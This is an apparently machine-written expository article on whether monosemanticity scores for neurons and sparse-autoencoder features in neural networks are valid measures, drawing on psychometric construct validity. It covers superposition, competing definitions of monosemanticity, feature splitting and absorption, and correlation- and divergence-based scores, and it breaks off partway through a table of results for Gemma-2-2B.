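# Construct validity of monosemanticity scores for neurons and features

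## Neurons, features and the problem of measuring what they mean

Monosemanticity is the property of responding to a single concept. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A part that responds only to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge is monosemantic, while one that responds to bridges, tax forms and the word "although" is polysemantic. The distinction matters for AI safety because a part with one clear meaning could help explain a model's behaviour, or perhaps help detect behaviour such as deception. Researchers can't see what a network's parts mean just by looking at them, so they compute scores, which can go up or down for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure intelligence and anxiety, and they use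 the term construct validity for how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property.

### More concepts than neurons

A neural network passes its input through a series of linear maps (weighted sums plus a constant) with simple nonlinear functions in between. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each output coordinate of a linear map a neuron, and its value on a given input its activation. The activations of $d$ neurons form a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has an activation at every token.

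Neurons would be easier to interpret if each represented one concept, and some do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in an image classifier that clearly detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates the usual case with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Brains may be similar. The human neuron that became famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

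The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. Since there are more directions than neurons, the directions cannot all lie along the neurons' axes, and a single neuron ends up with a share of several concepts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, red, green and blue. The network can assign them the directions

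$$w_{\text{red}}=(1,0),\quad w_{\text{green}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_{\text{blue}}=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A colour with amounts $r$, $g$ and $b$ of the three then produces the activations

$$h_1 = r-\tfrac12(g+b),\qquad h_2=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(g-b).$$

Neither neuron has a one-word meaning. The first rises with red and falls with both green and blue, while the second rises with green and falls with blue. Each colour can still be read out by projecting the activations onto its direction and setting any negative result to zero with the function ReLU (rectified linear unit). For pure red, the projections onto the red, green and blue directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. For red and green together at full strength, the projections are 1/2, 1/2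 and −1, so the readout finds the correct two colours but at half their strength. Errors of this kind are called interference.

The scheme fails when all three colours can be present. A dark red with $(r,g,b)=(1/3,0,0)$ and a salmon with $(1,2/3,2/3)$ both land on the point $(1/3,0)$, so no readout can tell them apart. If at most two colours are active at once, each point comes from only one combination. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each input contains only a few of the concepts the network can represent.

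Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five artificial concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$, so high-dimensional spaces have far more room. Ivanitskiy and colleagues have since proved, for a simplified version of the model, that a ReLU readout can identify the active concepts exactly. If the directions are well spread, it succeeds on every input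 as long as the number of active concepts stays below the order of $\sqrt d$.

It is less certain how much of this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues think there is now ample evidence of superposition in trained models, but note that some interpretable structure has a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A score that treats one direction as the natural unit of meaning assumes the simpler geometry.

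### Sparse autoencoders and what they optimise

If concepts have directions that do not line up with neurons, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the model's activation vector $\mathbf x$ at some layer and computes an activation for each of $F$ features:

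$$f_i(\mathbf x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf W^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf x+b^{\text{enc}}_i\right).$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the features' directions, each weighted by its activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\mathbf b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{F}f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}.$$

Training adjusts all the weights $\mathbf W$ and constants $b$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many inputs:

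$$\mathcal L=R+\lambda S,\qquad R=\sum_{j}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{F}\ell_i\,f_i(\mathbf x),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of feature $i$'s decoder direction. $R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The term $\lambda S$ is a sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty in the jargon, which grows with the total activation of the features and so pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Multiplying by the length of the decoder direction closes a loophole, since otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to match, and pay almost no penalty.

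The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, including one that responds to descriptions of and references to the Golden Gate Bridge. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

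"Feature" has more than one meaning in this literature. Elhage and colleagues use it for the properties of the input that a network represents, and SAE researchers use it for the directions their dictionaries learn. It is an open question whether the learned directions match those properties, so it helps to keep "feature" for the learned direction and "concept" for a property of inputs that a person could recognise and name.

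The SAE loss has no term for meaning. The hope that SAE features will be monosemantic comes from the idea that if a model's activations really are sparse sums of concept directions, a dictionary that reconstructs them with as little activation as possible should find those directions. This argument is reasonable but has gaps. One gap appears when concepts often occur together. If two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both occur at strength 1, two separate features reconstruct the pair perfectly at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single extra feature of length 1, pointing halfway between them, does the same at a penalty of $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. An SAE with spare features therefore lowers its loss by learning the combination. The loss is the same whether a person would call that combination a concept in its own right, as they sometimes would ("red car"),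 or an accident of which texts were in the training data.

Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for the interpretable features they want, and write that they have no gold-standard way of assessing a dictionary. They found that dictionaries with low loss tend to contain interpretable features, but they observed this under only one choice of $\lambda$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add that monosemanticity is a property of a single feature, whereas reconstruction quality is a property of the whole set of features.

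### Constructs and scores

Psychologists call a property like this a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute of people that the psychologist postulates and assumes to show up in test performance. The definition fits monosemanticity well if we replace people with units (neurons or features). Their paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Some tests could be checked against an outcome, but personality tests often had no outcome measure that anybody fully trusted, not even a psychiatrist's rating. Construct validation was meant for such cases.

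A score may measure something other than its intended construct, and people who look only at the score may not notice. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, discuss a well-known failure, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Its subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared them with the subtests of a general test of mental alertness. The three social subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but sense of humour correlated .48 with the alertness test's comprehension subtest, and recognition of mental states correlated .47 with its vocabulary subtest. High scores for social intelligence therefore seem to have mostly reflected verbal ability.

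Scores for units in a network carry the same risk. In one common procedure, a language model writes a description of a feature and a second model uses it to predict when the feature activates. Zhang and Wang point out that the result depends on both language models, the choice of texts and how fine-grained the concepts are, as well as on the feature.

Several kinds of evidence can expose such problems. A score is reliable if it stays the same when only arbitrary details of the procedure change, such as which sample of text the researcher drew. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different constructs. The social intelligence test lacked discriminant validity. In a known-answer test, the researcher checks the score on cases where the correct result is known beforehand, such as randomly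 generated units. A score has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that matters, such as how the model's output changes when someone alters the unit.

Campbell and Fiske set out the convergent and discriminant checks together and proposed a table of correlations for carrying them out. They saw reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, with reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. By that standard, agreement between two scores that use the same language model as judge and the same texts is weak evidence of validity, because the scores are nearly the same measurement made twice.

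A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl explain that the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. If SAE features scored no higher than neurons on some measure of monosemanticity, for example, the fault could lie in the measure, the superposition hypothesis or the particular SAE. One result is not enough to tell which, so Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to check many predictions of different kinds before putting much trust in a test.

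### What validity is a property of

Psychologists still disagree about what "valid" describes. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so the same test can support some conclusions and not others. Messick went further in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), applying validity to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, and counting the consequences of using a test as part of the evidence. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden instead treated validity as a property of the test itself. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

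The dispute matters in practice for monosemanticity scores. On Messick's view, a score could be good enough for deciding which features a researcher should look at first but nowhere near good enough for certifying a deception alarm. The definition of Borsboom and colleagues raises a more basic worry, that monosemanticity may not exist as a single attribute that units have more or less of. In that case, even strong agreement among the scores would prove little, since they could all reflect something else, such as how often a unit is active. It seems sensible to judge validity separately for each use, as Messick does, and to ask each time whether differences in monosemanticity cause the differences in scores.

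### The same approach applied to AI benchmarks

AI researchers have already applied these methods to their own tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 are meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 are meant to measure aspects of safety such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They grouped benchmarks meant to measure similar things under one concept, ranked the models on each benchmark, and tested whether the rankings agreed more within a concept than between concepts. They excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis, four because the models' scores barely differed and four because of problems with answer formats.

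Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, and correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were frequently near zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, rankings for reasoning agreed with rankings for knowledge about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves, so the benchmarks did not measure reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes ambiguous situations and asks, for example, which of two people who go to the gym together is strong, where the right answer is that one cannot tell. Both biased models and models that reason badly get this wrong, and rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

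Benchmarks for refusal did clearly measure something different from benchmarks for over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), as their designers intended. Desai and colleagues also warn that weak agreement between benchmarks does not necessarily mean they are poorly built, because a concept like bias may have several dimensions that do not vary together. Their comparisons between concepts do not correct for general ability, which could raise all the correlations.

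Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared answer format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to whether a language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the contribution of a shared concept disappeared. Monosemanticity scores based on written explanations also usually use a language model as judge, so agreement among them could come from the judge.

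## What it means for a unit to be monosemantic

A monosemanticity score depends on a definition of monosemanticity, and researchers use at least four. These definitions mostly give the same answer on easy cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that has a high activation whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone changes it. Few people would object to calling that neuron monosemantic. But many units meet only some of these conditions, and whether they count as monosemantic depends on the definition.

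### Four definitions

The first and usual definition is that the unit responds to a single concept. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and adds that the concept must be coherent. Whether a unit meets the single-concept definition depends only on which inputs activate it.

Under the similarity definition, a unit is monosemantic if the inputs that activate it resemble one another, so no one has to name a concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) applies this to SAEs trained on image models. It describes each image by the set of SAE features active on it, and rates a feature as more monosemantic if two images that activate it tend to share more features than they differ in. But a unit can have one meaning without having similar inputs.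 A feature for the colour blue activates on skies, jeans and swimming pools, which have little else in common. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that a unit can have a consistent, readable label and still get a low similarity score if the items that activate it are spread widely. A unit can also respond to two concepts and have similar inputs. For example, if a unit responds to signatures and to dates, and the only images with either are scanned contracts, the images that activate it will look alike.

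The matching definition starts from a fixed list of concepts and pairs units with items on it. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, describe monosemantic neurons as standing in one-to-one correspondence with concepts. In their formal version, the concepts $A_1,\dots,A_m$ divide all inputs into groups that do not overlap, and a neuron $z$ is monosemantic if every input $x$ that activates it falls in the same group:

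$$\text{activation}(z,x)=1\;\Rightarrow\; x\in A_j .$$

This is weaker than a one-to-one correspondence, which would require the neuron to respond only to $A_j$, to respond to all of $A_j$, and to be the only neuron that responds to $A_j$. Here only the first condition is required, so a neuron that fires on just one sentence in the corpus passes automatically. A unit that fired on all past-tense sentences and no others could meet all three conditions, provided no other unit did the same, but it would still do badly on the similarity definition because the sentences could be about anything.

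The single-role definition concerns what a unit does to the model's output, which is the last part of the "blue" example. Templeton and colleagues wanted evidence that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature produces relevant behaviour. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that an SAE feature can meet one of these criteria without the other, because the encoder governs when the feature is active and the decoder governs its effect.

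Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Features tied to static information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, although even these typically spread over several directions. Features tied to operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse effects. So a feature can have a clear description of its inputs without having a single role. A unit could also have a single role but two triggers, for example if it fired at the end of a paragraph and at the end of a line of code, and made a line break more likely in both places.

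### Animals, dogs and spaniels

Three of these definitions depend, explicitly or implicitly, on what counts as one concept. The similarity definition has a related problem, because someone has to choose how similar is similar enough. Concepts can be broad or narrow, as with "animal", "dog" and "spaniel". A unit that responds to all dogs is monosemantic if the list of concepts includes species, but polysemantic if it includes only breeds. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) makes the same point about a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. It therefore does not treat monosemanticity as a fixed formal definition and only compares populations of neurons.

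A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, but relatedness comes in degrees, so whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on where someone draws the line. Cats and dogs are related, so a unit that responds to both would not count. Bridges and tunnels are also related, and bridges and ferries a little less so. A unit that responds to bridges and ferries could therefore be monosemantic under a loose standard of relatedness and polysemantic under a stricter one.

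Yan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by requiring that concepts not overlap, but this rules out any list that contains both "animal" and "dog". The requirement also suits language poorly, because a past-tense sentence about a spaniel belongs in at least two groups.

Definitions also differ on which concepts count. Yan and colleagues include only properties that most people would recognise, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* also counts concepts that matter to the model's computation but have no human equivalent. A unit that tracked one of these would be monosemantic under the broader definition, but people who inspected its inputs would probably see no common pattern.

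### Is there a right level?

If a model's activations are built from a definite set of basic pieces, those pieces would be the natural concept set. Leask and colleagues call such pieces canonical units and require them to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller pieces). They argue that SAEs do not find canonical units.

Their first experiment tested completeness. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features overlapped with ones the smaller SAE already had, and adding them made its reconstruction worse unless they replaced the originals. Others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE must have been missing something. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing close to it.

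To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones on average. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, space, and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

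Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which favours combined features like the "red car" one described earlier. Even when the concepts are independent, a large SAE can learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". The set of features may also not be unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that changing only the random initialisation changed which features an SAE learned.

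The meta-SAE behind the Einstein result accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decomposition is incomplete. A feature can also have one meaning even if its direction has parts. If the Einstein feature fires only on Einstein, it responds to one concept, just as "spaniel" is one concept even though a dictionary defines it using others. The experiments are better evidence against a privileged list of units than against the monosemanticity of any particular feature.

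The best reply so far comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the model's representation of an input is a sum $f(x)=Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are $M$ well-spread atomic directions and at most $K$ of the strengths in $z(x)$ are above zero for any input. They prove that if the strengths vary freely enough in every combination of $K$ atoms, no other dictionary can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features per input, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$. The "blue square" trick fails under these assumptions because a single combined feature works only when the strengths of blue and square rise and fall together, so it cannot reproduce a faint blue with a strong square.

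A second theorem covers SAEs too small to hold every atom. With the right level of sparsity, they should recover the most frequent atoms first and add rarer ones as they grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal component analysis, an older method that does not use sparsity, shared at most 15%. Some polysemantic features also split in larger SAEs. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE fired on both mathematical transforms and the *Transformers* films, and the largest SAE had separate features for these.

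This is decent evidence that SAE features are less arbitrary than Leask and colleagues suggested. It doesn't show that the stable features are atoms, since a bias common to all SAEs would also produce stable features. The tests also used embedding models, whereas Leask and colleagues worked with models that generate text. If the theory is right, though, concepts at different levels of generality, such as "animal", "dog" and "spaniel", could all be atoms, since the largest SAE contained chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. A dog unit would then be monosemantic because it matches one atom, however many breeds activate it.

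*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) instead proposes choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. A separate feature for "red car" always reduces the number of active features, but shortens the whole description only if red cars are common enough. This rule gives a definite answer for a given collection of texts, but the answer could change with the collection.

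Even if models have natural units, these may not be the ones people use. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features from three language models with HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings using small units called sememes. A single feature recovered a sememe almost completely in only about 1% of cases, and most sememes took more than six features. The search kept whichever combination matched best, so it may have added features that helped only slightly, and HowNet has gaps and errors. Still, the combinations matched substantially better than the best single features. Under the matching definition, with HowNet as the list of concepts, hardly any of these features would count as monosemantic, although many might respond to something narrower and coherent. For now, it seems safest for researchers to treat the concept set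 as a choice and state it along with their verdict.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature, the best-known from an SAE, is a hard case for all four definitions. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of these activations from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match), and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker.

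An online commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the feature's name because, by the same ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case where the feature is active, and the name fits fewer than 10% of its activations. The 10% figure is an estimate by eye from a graph, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. Weak activations may represent low confidence, or things merely related to the bridge. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or other features may interfere. Their description of the feature may also be slightly wrong. They add that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that one can often set weak activations to zero without much loss in reconstruction. One reply to the commentary proposes, as a compromise, weighting each activation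 by its strength when calculating how much of the feature's activity concerns the bridge.

So the feature is monosemantic above some threshold but polysemantic if every non-zero activation counts. A broader name such as "landmarks" would cover more of the weak activations, but not the irrelevant ones. The feature's effect on output doesn't settle whether it is monosemantic either. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is striking evidence of what a very strong activation does, but we learn little from it about the weak ones that make up most of the feature's ordinary activity.

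### Splitting, absorption and sharding

The other hard cases involve several features at once. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite an example from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. All four features are monosemantic at some level, so splitting doesn't make any of them defective. But because of splitting, two SAEs can get different verdicts when judged against the same list of concepts.

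*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a reason for splitting. Dictionary learning finds stable features when switching one off leaves the others free to take their usual range of values. Nested concepts break this condition, since an input without an animal cannot contain a dog. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad feature should return once the SAE is large enough, and it did for words beginning with "a". When they let the smaller SAEs use more features per input, the broad feature did not disappear, so at least some splitting may come from overly strict sparsity settings.

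Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features that detect the first letter of a word. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the sparsity penalty is smaller if the "lion" feature's direction includes the "starts with L" direction and the general feature does not fire. The general feature then fires on words starting with L, with arbitrary exceptions such as "lion". Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

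The damaged feature still satisfies Yan and colleagues' formula, because everything that activates it starts with L. It also satisfies the similarity definition. It fails only if the feature has to respond to *all* words starting with L, and looking at the inputs that activate it won't reveal that failure. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found this kind of coverage harder to measure than the relevance of a feature's active inputs.

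Even whether a feature counts as absorbed can depend on the definition used. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák applied two tests for absorption to the property of being capitalised. The test based on directions found a rate of 12%, compared with 3% for random directions. The test based on the model's output found no cases among 273 tokens. This is a small study of one property, but it shows the difference between what a feature represents and how it affects the model's output.

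Zhang and Wang call it sharding when several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might split colour into one feature for colour near gendered words and another for colour elsewhere. Zhang and Wang found a pair like this in an SAE trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One fired 316 times, on contexts with "the", and the other fired 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only 7 times, yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical directions.

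Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active. Both additions made the token "aim" more likely, by similar amounts, and changed the output in nearly the same way. The experiment covered one pair and 18 prompts, so it shows that sharding can happen but not how often. Each feature looks monosemantic judged by its inputs, but the pair breaks the one-to-one match, and a name based on inputs ("definite article") would leave out their shared effect on the output.

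### Properties of a unit and properties of a dictionary

Absorption and sharding are visible only when one compares features, whereas monosemanticity concerns one feature at a time. Zhang and Wang list monosemanticity as one of five requirements for a good dictionary. The other four are that every concept has a feature (completeness), no two features represent the same concept (non-redundancy), no feature is permanently inactive, and few features are active on any one input.

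These properties can vary independently. A dictionary could contain one flawless feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and nothing else of use. The model's own neurons are a complete dictionary, since they reproduce its activations perfectly, but they are also the standard example of polysemantic units. In three language models, Hu and colleagues found that neurons reconstructed the activations well but scored poorly on a measure of how distinguishable the units were, while features from existing SAEs reconstructed the activations less well but were usually easier to tell apart.

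The full matching definition mixes the two kinds of property. Whether a unit is the only one for its concept depends on all the other units, so a unit that met the definition would stop meeting it if a duplicate were added to the dictionary, even though the unit itself had not changed. It seems cleaner to judge a single unit by whether it responds to all and only the instances of a concept, and to treat redundancy as a separate question about the dictionary.

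### What a valid score would need

To use the single-concept definition, a researcher has to state the concept set and the activation level above which a unit counts as responding. The score should use inputs from the whole range above that level, including those that activate the unit less strongly, and should fall if the unit also responds to a second, rarer concept. It should not rise merely because a unit seldom fires.

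A score based on the similarity definition needs to measure how alike inputs are without relying on the dictionary under test. If the SAE's own features describe the inputs, as in the image study, a change elsewhere in the dictionary can alter a feature's score. A "blue" feature must also be able to score well even though blue things vary widely. Otherwise, users should treat the score as a measure of how narrow a feature's contexts are.

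The matching definition requires a list of concepts with some independent justification, and inputs that people have labelled with those concepts. The score must count both activations outside the concept and instances of the concept that don't activate the unit, because absorption shows up only in the second count. Researchers should also report whether the result holds with a finer or coarser list.

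Testing whether a unit meets the single-role definition requires changing its activation, at strengths that occur naturally, and observing the output in many contexts. A score computed from activations alone could replace these experiments only if it predicted their results.

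## Scores computed from activations: correlation, similarity, sparsity and reconstruction

Many scores need only a unit's activations on a collection of inputs, together with labels for those inputs or some way of comparing them. These scores can disagree badly about the same unit, as an invented example shows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found features that fire on close-up pictures of koalas and others that fire on hockey. In the invented example, 10 of 1,000 images show koalas and another 10 show ice hockey. Unit P fires at strength 1 on two koala images and two hockey images, and on nothing else. Unit Q fires at strength 1 on all 10 koala images and on nothing else. Q responds to one concept and P to two unrelated ones, so a monosemanticity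 score should rank Q above P.

### Selectivity for known concepts

If a researcher has a list of concepts, an obvious thing to measure is how much of a unit's total response goes to one of them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, did this for small networks whose inputs they built from 512 artificial concepts. For each neuron $i$ they computed

$$r_i=\frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(a_{ij},0)+\delta},$$

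where $a_{ij}$ is the neuron's activation on an input that contains only concept $j$, at full strength. The tiny constant $\delta=10^{-10}$ prevents division by zero. To apply the ratio to P and Q, one can use the average activation on each kind of image. P averages 0.2 on koalas and 0.2 on hockey, which gives $r=0.5$. Q responds only to koalas, so $r=1$.

Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if $r$ was above 0.999. They described the cut-off as arbitrary, but it mattered little in their networks, where a large group of neurons had an $r$ of almost exactly 1. It would matter more in a model without such a group.

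The ratio depends heavily on the list of concepts. P gets a perfect 1 if the list leaves out hockey, and Q can fall to 0.5 if the list separates sleeping koalas from climbing ones. The ratio also gives 0.5 to a unit that responds at strength 1 to koalas and at strength 0.01 to each of a hundred other concepts, although most people would find that unit much easier to interpret than P. Because Jermyn and colleagues presented concepts one at a time, a neuron that fired only when two concepts appeared together would score 0. Their method suits toy networks, where the researcher knows every concept and can switch each one on alone, but neither is possible for a large language model.

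A high $r$ also doesn't show that a unit covers the whole concept. A unit that fired on two of the koala images and nothing else would get 1, just like Q. The ordinary correlation between a unit's activations and a label (1 for koala images, 0 for the rest) distinguishes these two units. It is 1 for Q, 0.45 for the two-koala unit and 0.31 for P. Correlation therefore comes closer to the full matching definition, since it falls both when the unit fires outside the concept and when it misses instances. However, a middling correlation doesn't show which kind of error caused it.

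Sparse probing frames the same idea as a prediction problem. The researcher picks $k$ units, usually the ones that best separate labelled examples, and trains a simple classifier to predict from their activations whether the concept is present. The score is the classifier's performance on new examples. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself, and a high score would then reflect the classifier rather than the units.

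With $k=1$, sparse probing tests whether a single unit is enough to detect the concept. Accuracy is a poor measure of this for rare concepts. A classifier that labels an image "koala" whenever P fires makes 10 mistakes on the 1,000 images, missing eight koalas and mislabeling two hockey games, so it is 99% accurate. A classifier that never uses the label "koala" is also 99% accurate. Precision and recall are more informative, because they show that only half of the images P fires on are koalas and that P fires on only a fifth of the koalas.

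Larger values of $k$ make the result harder to attribute to any one unit. If the classifier can also use a unit that fires on every hockey image, it can learn to ignore P whenever that unit is active. P's false alarms then disappear, even though P is as polysemantic as before. A probe that uses every unit measures how much information the whole dictionary has kept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* includes probes of this kind for 100 image classes. Probes on CLIP's original activations were 90% accurate, compared with 87–88% for SAEs with 64 active features per image and 56–72% for SAEs with 10. The sparser SAEs had lost information about the classes, but this loss doesn't measure how monosemantic their individual features are.

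### Separating distributions of activations

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) first took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how many of them the concepts shared. With parts of speech as the concepts, all of them shared about 38% of these units among a language model's own neurons, and about 18% in an SAE with roughly 16,000 features. They considered this measure too coarse, because a unit can be active for two concepts at very different strengths, so their main score compares whole distributions of activations.

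Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activations on inputs with concept $i$, for $k$ concepts, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions. Writing $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the score are

$$\mathrm{JSD}=H(M)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i),\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 k}}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the unit behaves the same way on every concept, because averaging the distributions then changes nothing, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With koalas and hockey as the two concepts, P gets 0 because it fires on two images out of ten for each, while Q gets 1.

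Fereidouni and colleagues averaged $D$ over all the units in a layer, using labels from five datasets: parts of speech, news topics, emotions, encyclopaedia categories and named entities such as people and places. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, where "active" is the average number of features active at once:

| Units | Active | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopaedia | Named entities |
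|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | all | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

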